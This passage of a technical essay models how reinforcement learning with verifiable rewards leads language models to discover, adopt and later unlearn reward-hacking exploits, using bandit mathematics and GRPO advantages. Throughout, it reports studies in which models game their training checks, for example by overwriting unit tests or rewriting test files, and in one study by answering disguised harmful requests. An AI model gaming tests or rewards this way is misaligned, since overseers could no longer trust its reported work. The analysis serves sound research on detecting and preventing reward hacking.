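which is 0.022 for 20,000 steps and 0.0037 for a million. The regret is then at most of the order of √(T ln T) for every gap. If the gap is larger than about 2η, the logarithmic bound applies. If it is smaller, even a learner that always picks the wrong arm loses only ΔT, which is itself of the order of √(T ln T). When the run length is unknown, a rate that decreases as √(ln t/t) gives nearly the same guarantee.

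For more than two arms, they prove a similar result only when all wrong arms have the same gap. In that case, η = 1/√T gives regret of order K√T. The bandit with two good arms and many bad ones shows that no bound this good holds in general. At η = √(ln T/T), noise can decide which arm wins whenever Δ is below a constant times √η, and setting Δ at that limit gives regret of order at least T^(3/4).

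Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, also use the run length T to set the learning rate, but let the rate fall exponentially from 1/18 to 1/(18T). Over a million steps, it halves about every 50,000 steps. They prove, without using the gap, that the number of steps needed to reach an expected shortfall of ε is between the order of 1/ε and 1/ε³, up to logarithms. The bound still contains the inverse square of the best arm's lowest probability during the run, so a run that gets close to a wrong corner can take a very long time. They note that their result does not imply convergence to the best arm in the limit, because the learning rate goes to zero.

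In their simulations with ten arms and gaps of 0.5 or 0.1, the method did about as well as two versions of the algorithm that use the true mean rewards to set their rates. One of those versions is a weak baseline, however, because its prescribed rate is about 0.000008 for a gap of 0.1. Late in the run, the decaying rate also became too small for the learner to make progress. To address this, they restarted the schedule repeatedly, beginning with 5,000 steps and doubling the length each time, but they have no convergence analysis of that version.

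Keeping the best of several runs also helps when only the final policy matters. At the 15.5% failure rate of the two-armed simulation with η = 5Δ, three independent runs would all fail about 0.4% of the time. The learner then has to compare the runs' rewards accurately enough to tell a successful run from a failed one, which takes more samples when the gap is small.

A decaying schedule takes its largest steps at the beginning, when noise determines which arm gets ahead. The simulations in *Small steps no more* and Lattimore's analysis both favour small steps early and larger ones later. Lattimore's proof needs the tiny learning rate only to stop the best arm from falling behind. Once that arm has a clear lead, the rest of the proof works for any η up to Δ/4, which is thousands of times larger when Δ = 0.1. The difficulty is knowing when to switch, because the learner can tell that an arm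 has a clear lead but not whether that arm is the best one or just got ahead by chance.

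## How an early incumbent delays the discovery of an exploit

Developers train language models with methods closely related to the softmax gradient bandit. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to a prompt, a program such as a set of unit tests scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. If the program has a loophole, a response can earn full reward without completing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a function may instead overwrite the tests so that they pass. This exploit corresponds to an arm with a high mean reward and a tiny initial probability, and the incumbent is an honest attempt at the task.

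An honest incumbent that takes most of the probability early in training can delay the discovery of the exploit, possibly past the end of the run, because the update can reinforce only what the model samples.

### The expected wait

Let p be the probability that a single response uses the exploit, and let N be the number of responses per update. The chance that at least one response in an update uses it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about Np when Np is small. The expected wait is then about

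1/(Np) updates.

With p at 1 in 10,000 and N = 1,000, the wait is about ten updates. If the honest behaviour then grows from 50% to 99%, everything else shares 1% instead of 50%. Provided the other behaviours keep their relative odds, p falls fifty-fold to 2 in a million and the wait rises to 500 updates. A run of 200 updates would almost certainly find the exploit at the original p, but at the lower p about two thirds of such runs would never sample it.

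The exploit's probability falls fifty-fold if only the honest behaviour's logit rises. If training also lowers the logits of failed attempts, the exploit's probability falls by less. The table compares three ways for the honest behaviour to go from 50% to 99% probability when failed attempts make up nearly all the rest.

| What moves | Exploit's probability afterwards | Expected wait, N = 1,000 |
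|---|---|---|
| honest logit rises by 4.6 | 2 in a million | 500 updates |
| honest logit rises by 2.3, failures' logit falls by 2.3 | 2 in 100,000 | 50 updates |
| failures' logit falls by 4.6 | 2 in 10,000 | about 5 updates |

The middle row shows the average effect of the plain softmax gradient when each behaviour has its own logit. The exploit is so rare that its logit barely moves.

The last row matches the optimum of training with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution. At that optimum, each response's probability is its starting probability times a factor that depends only on its reward. An exploit that earns as much as an honest solution therefore keeps its starting odds against it, and Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe such training as a filter. They also note that ordinary gradient steps depart from the filter.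 If each prompt has its own parameters, the logarithm of the ratio between two equally rewarded responses changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

where V is the share of responses that pass the check. As with tied arms in a bandit, the more common response gains on the rarer one until the model stops failing.

No theorem establishes which row fits a real language model, because all of its responses depend on the same parameters. Long responses may make an exploit even harder to discover. Suppose an exploit requires ten consecutive unusual choices, each with a probability of 40%, so that p is about 1 in 10,000. If training cuts each probability to 28%, p falls to about 3 in a million.

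### When the exploit is certain to turn up

Over a whole run, p changes from update to update. The chance that the exploit has not appeared after T updates is about

exp(−N × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)).

By the infinite-product test, the learner is certain to sample the exploit eventually if and only if this sum grows without limit in a run that has not yet sampled it. In the next table, p starts at 1 in 10,000 and N = 1,000.

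| How p changes | Not sampled after 100 updates | Not sampled after 1,000 updates | Never sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays constant | 0.005% | practically 0% | 0% |
| falls like 1/t, halving in the first 10 updates | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| halves every 10 updates | 22% | 22% | 22% |

In the last row, almost all of the learner's chances to find the exploit come in the first hundred updates, and training for longer adds practically nothing. Natural policy gradient without a baseline produces this pattern during a streak on one arm. With the plain softmax gradient and separate logits, as in the middle row of the first table, the share of failed attempts falls like 1/t and the exploit's probability only like 1/√t. The exploit is then certain to turn up, and the average wait is finite. (These figures, like the other waiting times in this section, come from direct calculation.)

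Truncated sampling can make p exactly zero. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. An exploit that depends on a token outside this set can't appear until training brings the token inside. A low sampling temperature also makes rare responses even rarer. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), for example, used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95 in its experiments with exploits in coding tasks.

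For a run of limited length, the size of the sum matters more than whether it would eventually diverge. To have a 95% chance of sampling the exploit, N times the sum must reach about 3. With 500 updates and N = 1,000, p must average about 6 in a million. Detecting an exploit this rare before training would take roughly a million samples from the starting model. This is possible with small models, as Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems before training, about a million in total.

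### What the group mean does to an unsampled exploit

Many RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, and response i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The group mean serves as the baseline, which the learner estimates afresh for every prompt.

If all G responses earn the same reward, whether they all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. The group therefore leaves the probability of an unsampled exploit unchanged.

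Even when the rewards in a group differ, the update doesn't change the logit of an unsampled arm, provided that each arm has its own logit. The softmax update to that logit is −ηπ(a) times the sum of the group's advantages, and that sum is always zero. The exploit's probability can still fall, but only because the honest arm's logit has risen.

The group mean also slows the incumbent's growth. When half the responses succeed, almost every group of 16 contains both successes and failures, but when 99% succeed, about 85% of groups contain no failures and so produce no update. As the honest behaviour nears certainty, it therefore crowds out other behaviours more slowly.

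A successful incumbent also protects against the exploit by earning the same reward. In the coding tasks of Deng and colleagues, a response earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposed. On a prompt that the model always solves honestly, an exploit would therefore have an advantage of zero, because the other responses in its group earn just as much. If the model never solves the prompt honestly, the exploit is the only way to earn the 3.

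This account treats each prompt as a separate bandit, but the updates for one prompt also change the model's responses to others. Li and colleagues measured this effect in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every answer exactly. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems with two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

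Before training, about 13% of the accepted probability was on wrong answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. The model was penalised for giving that answer on the other 63 problems, and because the problems shared parameters, the answer also became less likely on the one where it was accepted. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% (±5 points). In a control with separate parameters for each problem, the share barely depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer. So an exploit that works on only a few tasks can lose probability even when no honest behaviour competes with it on those tasks.

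The result depends on the step size. With the two largest learning rates under Adam, a common optimizer, training amplified even the wrong answers that only one problem accepted, in all ten runs. The main experiments used exact probabilities instead of samples, so discovery was never delayed. The study is therefore evidence about crowding-out, but not about how long discovery takes.

### How training narrows a model's outputs

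If training concentrates a model's responses on its early successes, its rare correct solutions should become rarer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 2,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. They measured how often it solved a problem on the first attempt and how often it solved it at least once in 256 attempts.

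| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

First-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while coverage fell by three points. The drop is small, but it is in the wrong direction, since correct answers to these problems earned reward throughout. After similar training, a model from the same family solved 19 of the 30 competition problems in AIME24. All 19 were among the 23 that the version without that training could solve.

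The waiting-time formula may explain why some solutions disappear. With 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, each training problem gets about 230 responses over 450 steps. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average and this rate doesn't change, there is about a 40% chance that all 230 responses are wrong. The problem then gives no reward, while updates from other problems keep changing the model.

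More responses per prompt should help, and Yue and colleagues found better coverage with 32 than with eight. But the 32-response run lasted only 220 steps, and shorter training also narrows the outputs less. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its responses were as varied as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the trained model had lost particular solutions as well as randomness. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the wider conclusion that such training cannot take a model beyond its base, at least when a curriculum orders the tasks.

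Another measure of narrowing is entropy, the average unpredictability of the model's next token. Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. According to a reader's summary of their paper, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had by then made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

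Cui and colleagues describe the mechanism themselves in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation of an open-source training library. Entropy falls when the model's likeliest actions also have high advantages, and it rises when rare actions do. They found that the first case prevailed throughout training. They also fitted performance R to entropy H with the formula

R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b are constants. Under this fit, performance can't exceed b − a, the value it reaches when the entropy is gone.

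Entropy doesn't always fall during training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that it rose when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on random rewards without clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the policy. Random rewards favour no behaviour, so no behaviour deserved to become the incumbent. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the clipping threshold, the number of off-policy updates and the diversity of the training data influence entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a single run of a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

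These measurements are consistent with an incumbent delaying the discovery of an exploit, but none of them tests for that delay. The rewards in Yue's experiments had no planted exploit, and a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 hardly affects entropy, which is an average. A model could lose most of its entropy by dropping trivial variations in wording and still produce a rare exploit with nearly the same probability as before.

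### Exploits that appear unaided and exploits with a seed

Some models find exploits without help. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the test. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle.

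The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the total. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had begun to exploit the test, and cheating rates in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%. Llama 3.1-8B never started exploiting it.

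This fits the waiting-time formula, since the fine-tuning may have raised p from almost zero to a level at which a few thousand samples would include the exploit. The other 98.8% of the examples were honest solutions, so the fine-tuning also strengthened the honest incumbent, but the exploit still took over.

In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them examples of cheating. All three small models tested started cheating later at 5% than at the higher shares. One model reached a final cheating rate of about 80% at every share, as expected if the lower share only delayed cheating. For the other two, the 5% version levelled off at about 19% and 40%, against 45–52% for the higher shares. A delay alone doesn't explain that difference unless the runs stopped too soon to show a later rise.

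EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to produce exploits with many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, but the models learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In an example run, the measure of cheating grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of the measure's growth came from honest but faulty programs that passed weak tests.

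EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt didn't ask them to cheat, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. When the prompt asked for exploits, both found about 35%. Qwen could therefore find many exploits that it rarely used unprompted, and a single instruction can raise p several-fold.

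Other researchers deliberately make exploits easier to discover. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and put hints about the available exploits into the system prompt. In another condition, the model first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These designs are useful for studying what happens after a model discovers an exploit, but they can't show how long an unprompted model would take to find one. Incorrect tests also remove the competition between exploits and correct solutions, because a correct program may receive no reward.

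Exploits can emerge without any of these aids. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that models in a coding environment first tried and failed to rewrite the tests, then went back to solving the tasks legitimately, and later rewrote the tests successfully. Because the models had already tried to cheat, a lack of skill rather than a low p may have delayed the exploit, even though the middle phase looks like an honest incumbent taking over.

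Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) varies p most systematically. A one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus if the story contained a particular word. Each run used a different word. The table adds the expected wait for the first story with the word, assuming one batch of 128 stories per step.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Expected wait for the first | Steps until half the stories had it |
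|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | about 5 steps | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 3 steps | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 2 steps | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 1 step | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 1 step | 11 |

Rarer words took longer, but the model must have sampled even "Tuesday" within the first few steps in most runs of this kind. Nearly all the delay therefore came after the first sample, while the word's probability slowly rose. The rates are also rough, since they are all whole multiples of 1/640 and the figure for "Tuesday" probably rests on a single story. The experiment shows that a low starting rate delays takeover, but it doesn't show how exploits behave at rates like 1 in 100,000, where most of the delay would be the wait for the first sample.

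### Experiments that vary the competition

A test of whether an incumbent delays an exploit would have to start several runs with the same p, vary the strength of the honest behaviour, and count the updates until the exploit first appears. None of these studies does exactly that. Countdown-Code and the word experiment vary the exploit's starting rate rather than the strength of the honest behaviour.

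A second experiment by Prime Intellect comes closest. The hidden bonus was for the word "silver", and the visible task was to write a short text that met a list of formal requirements, such as a fixed number of sentences. The word and the bonus stayed the same while the visible task got easier or harder:

- when the model had to meet every requirement at once and its visible score stayed near zero, half the texts contained "silver" after 38 steps;
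- when only the easiest requirement counted and the score was perfect from the start, this took 47 steps;
- when the score was the average over all requirements and rose from 0.67 to 0.95, it took 58 steps;
- with seven requirements and a score that rose from 0.72 to 0.9, it took 77 steps.

The exploit appeared later if the model was still improving at the honest task. Prime Intellect attributes this to the two rewards competing for influence over the update. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have this effect, because a bonus counts for less in a group whose other scores vary widely.

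This mechanism differs from crowding-out because a text can both contain "silver" and meet the requirements, so the honest behaviour doesn't have to take probability away from the exploit. A perfect visible score gave little protection because the bonus was added on top of it and was the only thing left to learn. If an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward, as in the SimHack tasks, a learner with a perfect honest score gains nothing by switching to the exploit. Whether a strong incumbent delays an exploit or makes it easier to learn can therefore depend on how the designers combine the rewards. The post gives only one figure per setting, so random variation between runs could account for some of the differences.

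Attempts to strengthen the honest behaviour can backfire. The exploit took over sooner when the task forbade the letter "v", which "silver" contains, apparently because the ban made the visible score harder to improve. An instruction not to write about metals also shortened the time to takeover, from 64 steps to 41 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 66 to 53 in a larger one. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, which would mean a higher p.

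Deng and colleagues collected the largest set of runs (325), on coding problems with one of two loopholes. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses use the exploit. A higher starting rate of exploit use didn't always mean an earlier onset. The same starting model could reach onset at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt.

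More responses per prompt could bring the onset forward. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 responses raises N from 256 to 1,024 and cuts the expected wait in updates to a quarter. Larger groups are also more likely to provide a signal. At a 99% success rate, 15% of groups of 16 contain a failure, compared with 47% of groups of 64.

Problem order bears more directly on the incumbent. Training on the easiest problems first led to an earlier onset of the exploit than many other orders did, even though easy problems build up the honest behaviour. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems come last, and correct solutions to them are too rare to compete much with the exploit. That would fit the group-mean argument, but they did not vary the success rate separately to test it. They used a simulator fitted to a few small runs to help pick four problem orders. In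 real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

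## What happens once an exploit is sampled, and whether it can be undone

When a learner first samples an exploit, one response in its group usually earns more than all the others. Under GRPO, the size of the update hardly depends on how much more that response earned.

### One success among sixteen

Suppose the model writes N responses to a prompt. All but one earn the reward r, and the exploit earns r + m, where m is its margin. The group mean is r + m/N, so the exploit lies m(N − 1)/N above it and every other response lies m/N below it. Averaging the squares of these distances gives a variance of

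[m²(N − 1)² + (N − 1)m²] / N³ = m²(N − 1)/N²,

and hence a standard deviation of m√(N − 1)/N. Dividing by it gives the exploit an advantage of

√(N − 1),

and every other response −1/√(N − 1). With N = 16 these are 3.87 and −0.26. The margin m has cancelled, so an exploit that earns 0.01 more than its rivals gets the same push as one that earns 100 more.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an advantage of √((N − k)/k) for each of k equal successes among N responses. A lone success gets √(N − 1), the largest advantage any response in a group of N can have. The advantage falls to 1 when half the group succeeds.

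Some implementations compute the standard deviation with N − 1 in the denominator, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which lowers the lone exploit's advantage for N = 16 to 3.75. Many also add a small constant to the standard deviation, which matters only if the margin is of a similar size. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation has a larger effect. The lone exploit's advantage is then 15m/16, which at a margin of 0.01 is about 400 times smaller than with the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this omission as the difference between GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO.

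The cancellation happens only when the other responses earn equal rewards. Suppose that in a group of 16, seven responses fail and earn 0, eight honest ones earn 1, and the exploit earns 1.1. The exploit's advantage is 1.06 and each honest success's is 0.86, so the update favours the exploit only slightly over honest behaviour. If all 15 other responses were honest successes, the exploit's advantage would be 3.87 and each honest response's would be −0.26. A small bonus on top of full marks therefore has the most effect once the model has mastered the honest task.

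The normalized advantage can also be too small. Computed from the true success rate p on a prompt, the advantage of a success is √((1 − p)/p), which is about 100 when p is 1 in 10,000. Computed from a group of 16, it can't exceed about 3.87. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that the group estimate severely underestimates the advantage of correct answers to extremely hard prompts. The same arithmetic applies to a rare exploit.

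### An exploit that scores highest is the best arm

If the exploit has the highest mean reward, the recovery theorem predicts that the learner will converge to it, so this convergence is not a failure of learning. A learner that explores better finds the exploit sooner, and one that never found it would be locked in to a suboptimal arm.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents in small gridworlds. The agents settled on locally rewarding strategies before they found safer ones, and finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration and entropy bonuses did not fix this. None of these could be expected to fix it where the training reward favours the unsafe strategy.

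In small groups, though, normalization can change which arm wins, because how often an arm scores higher matters more than by how much. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 10 on 30% of attempts and nothing otherwise, while honest work always earns 1. The exploit's mean reward is three times as high, but it loses 70% of its comparisons with honest work, so the learner moves toward honest work. Normalization instead helps an exploit that almost always beats honest work by a small margin, because the size of the margin is discarded.

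### From the first sample to takeover

In a bandit with one logit per arm, the advantages of a group add up to zero, so an arm's logit changes only by η/N times the sum of the advantages of its own samples. One exploit among 16 responses raises its own logit by 0.24η and lowers the honest arm's by as much. While the exploit is rare, such groups are rare too, and its log-odds grow on average by about

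2η√(N − 1)p

per group, where p is its probability. Growth is slow at first and then very fast. The following figures come from direct calculation, for N = 16 and an exploit that always earns slightly more than an honest response.

| Exploit's probability | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | about 1,280/η |
| 1% to 50% | about 17/η |
| 50% to 99% | about 17/η |

Without the division by the standard deviation, a margin of 0.01 would make the climb from 1% to 50% take about 5,800/η groups.

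Experiments on language models show the same fast second half. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, with a language model as the judge. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a planted feature, such as a particular word or praise of itself. The exploit took hold in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. They defined its onset by the gap between the two rewards and the feature's share of high-scoring responses, and it fell between step 68 and step 478. Over the next 100 steps, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in five of the six runs. In the sixth, the feature required a rigid output format, which the model managed only 66% of the time even when the prompt asked for it.

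In such measurements, an exploit's onset comes long after its first sample. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept every answer that lacked the required box. The model began exploiting it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. At 256 responses per step, those samples were less than 1% of what the model had written by then.

A model taken over by an exploit can also lose its ability to solve the task honestly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose test harness had three loopholes. The share of programs that passed a complete set of tests rose to 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the faulty harness reached 86%. The share of exploits rose to about 65% over the last sixty steps. In the coding environment of *From Rebound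 to Remedy*, where models could rewrite their own tests, exploits made up 99.9% of Phi-4-mini's final responses and 78.9% of Llama-3.2-3B's. The fall in cheating attempts between steps 10 and 25 was not a recovery, because the reward for rewriting the tests never changed.

How close a model is to the corner depends on how it is sampled. Khalifa and colleagues found that their primed Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always took its most likely next token, and on 85.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Training also samples randomly, so the lower figure better indicates how much non-cheating behaviour a later update would have to work with. The remaining 15% may include failed attempts as well as honest solutions.

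### Repairing the reward

Lock-in in the strict sense begins when the designers correct the reward. The exploit is then a wrong arm with nearly all the probability.

Suppose honest behaviour pays 0.7 and has fallen to a probability of one in a million. The designers close the loophole, so that the exploit now pays 0. With a reward gap of 0.7, the two-armed escape time of 1/(2ηΔπ₀) comes to about

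710,000/η steps.

A sampled learner without a baseline escapes in rare jumps. Sampling the exploit no longer changes the policy, because the exploit's reward is now 0, so the learner waits a million steps on average before it first samples the honest arm. With η = 1, that sample quadruples the honest arm's probability, and the whole escape takes about 1.3 million steps on average.

A penalty seems the obvious way to speed this up. If the exploit pays −1, the learner gets a negative signal on practically every step. But the gap has only grown from 0.7 to 1.7, and the escape still takes about

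290,000/η steps.

Recovery is slow because the update to the sampled arm's logit is multiplied by 1 − π, where π is that arm's probability. When the exploit's probability is 99.9999%, each sample with a penalty of −1 lowers its logit by one millionth of η. Even with a penalty of −100, the two arms would take about 5,000/η steps to become level. Natural policy gradient (NPG) doesn't have this factor, so a penalty of −1 would bring them level after about 14/η samples of the exploit.

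With group-normalized advantages, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because a group of 16 exploits produces no update whether each earns −1 or −100. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the chance that a group is unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, as p^G + (1 − p)^G for success rate p and group size G. If one response in a million is honest and groups have 16 responses, 99.998% of groups are unanimous. On average, only one group in 62,500 contains an honest response, and the escape takes about 129,000/η groups whatever the penalty.

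This lock-in is still temporary in principle. A unanimous group doesn't change the logits, so the honest arm keeps its probability and the learner will eventually sample it. Under truncated sampling, however, that probability may be exactly zero, in which case neither a penalty nor more training can undo the lock-in.

With separate logits, making honest behaviour rare takes a time comparable to recovering it. If the exploit paid 1 before the repair, it paid 0.3 more than honest behaviour, and the plain gradient needed about 1.7 million/η steps to push honest behaviour from even odds down to a probability of one in a million. Recovery takes 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of that time. A short run could reach such a low probability only with large steps or through some mechanism that the two-armed bandit leaves out.

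### Earlier checkpoints and outside samples

The designers can also restore a copy of the model saved before the takeover, or train on honest responses from another source, such as human programmers or another model. The table compares these remedies by the honest arm's probability at the moment of repair. The second and third columns show how many steps the on-policy learner needs to reach even odds. The last column shows how many outside honest samples would achieve the same, treating each as if the policy had drawn it and earned 0.7.

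| Honest probability at the repair | Exploit pays 0 | Exploit pays −1 | Outside honest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5/η | 3.9/η | 2.2/η |
| 1% | 77/η | 32/η | 4/η |
| 0.01% | 7,200/η | 2,900/η | 7/η |
| one in a million | 710,000/η | 290,000/η | 11/η |

Restoring an earlier checkpoint moves the learner up the table. Going from the last row to the second cuts the wait by a factor of more than 9,000, but loses whatever else the model learned in between. This works only if somebody noticed the exploit, repaired the reward and kept an old enough copy. An exploit can go from a few per cent of responses to most of them within 100 steps, so a run that saves its model every 500 steps may have nothing between a nearly clean copy and a spoiled one. The clean copy may also still have whatever made the exploit easy to find, so going back without repairing the reward mostly delays the exploit's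 return.

The effect of outside samples hardly depends on the row. An honest sample raises the honest logit by η × 0.7 × (1 − π(honest)), which is close to its maximum of 0.7η when honest behaviour is rare. The exploit's logit lead is the logarithm of its odds, so it is only about 14 when honest behaviour has a probability of one in a million.

Importance sampling would undo this gain. For the plain softmax gradient, it multiplies each outside sample by π(a)/μ(a), where μ is the distribution the samples come from. If half of all samples are honest ones from outside, this factor is about two in a million, and the full delay returns. The method is fast because it omits this correction, which makes it a form of imitation. Imitation reinforces whatever the outside samples contain, including any cheats that slipped through, and Countdown-Code showed that a small amount of contamination can be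 enough to seed an exploit.

In GRPO, adding an outside sample would also break up the unanimous groups. *Save Your Saturated Data* studies the opposite case, where all the original responses are correct and the learner adds artificial zero-reward responses to recover a signal. After a repair, adding one honest success to 16 exploits would give the success an advantage of 4 and each exploit −0.25. Fewer than 30/η such groups would make the arms equally likely, compared with 129,000/η without the added success. *Save Your Saturated Data* also warns that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

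The analysis above treats behaviours as separate arms and assumes plain gradient steps. Parameters shared across prompts can also revive honest behaviour on a prompt where the model never samples it, or spread the exploit to prompts where it has not yet appeared. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalised changes to the model's predictions over the prompt text alone, leaving responses free. This kept exploit rates under 3% on three tasks where ordinary training reached up to 100%, which suggests that the shared parameters matter a great deal. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size, which cancels changes in the overall scale of the gradient, as Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The tiny factor 1 − π can then largely drop out, and a steady penalty could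 move the policy off a corner in far fewer steps than the table gives. But the same rescaling also helps the learner into the corner, and it can't amplify the gradient of a unanimous group, which is exactly zero. No theorem covers shared parameters and Adam together, so the escape times are best read as describing the mechanism, and experiments have to settle how long real models take.

### What models did when the reward changed

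In the most direct test, Beigi and colleagues switched the training reward from the faulty harness to the complete tests when 40% of responses were exploits. The share fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they switched back, hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The quick fall fits the top of the table. At a 40% exploit rate, honest behaviour was never rare, so the policy did not have to escape from a corner. The 20 steps should not be taken as typical of a model that has cheated on nearly every response for a long time.

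The same formula can explain the quick return. A suppressed exploit is slow to disappear for the same reason an incumbent is slow to be displaced. Under the plain gradient, going from 6% to 3% takes about as long as going from 40% to 6%, and reaching one in a million would take about a million steps. So when the faulty reward came back, roughly three responses in a hundred still used an exploit, and the learner didn't have to discover one again. Beigi and colleagues give a different reason: after the true reward had suppressed the behaviour, the model could still recognise what the harness would accept and describe how to exploit it. The two explanations could both be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them. A test could do so by restarting from two models with equal exploit rates, only one of which had the earlier training.

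The Phi-4-mini run that ended at 99.9% exploits would be a harder case, but nobody repaired its reward, so its recovery can only be estimated. Without write access to the tests, the final model solved 1.2% of the test problems, against 15.2% for a model trained without the loophole. If the designers had closed the loophole at that point and the training problems were similar, a batch of 256 responses would have contained about three correct solutions, far more than one in a million. About one in six groups of 16 responses would have had at least one. A response can rewrite the tests and still contain a correct program, so a 99.9% exploit rate is a poor measure of how rare correct solutions have become. The greater loss in this run was the skill to solve the problems, which the model would have had to relearn.

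Training on other prompts has worked less well than repairing the reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, which included a rule never to game an evaluation, and then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. When the model was not trained on the constitution first, its cheating rate on a set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and mixing in prompts that rewarded following it did not reduce the cheating.

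The same study rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps the original model answered 82% of them harmfully and the constitution-trained models 60%, but by step 120 the two were about level. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise, to 65% at step 120. In bandit terms, the exploit was still the best arm on the disguised requests, because the reward for good conduct applied only to other prompts. When Khursheed and colleagues afterwards put the constitution back into the model's instructions, harmful answers stayed well above their original rate.

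Some effects of the earlier training survived. On simple text tasks unlike the coding environments, the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original model after the same reinforcement learning.

### Penalties and the next-best exploit

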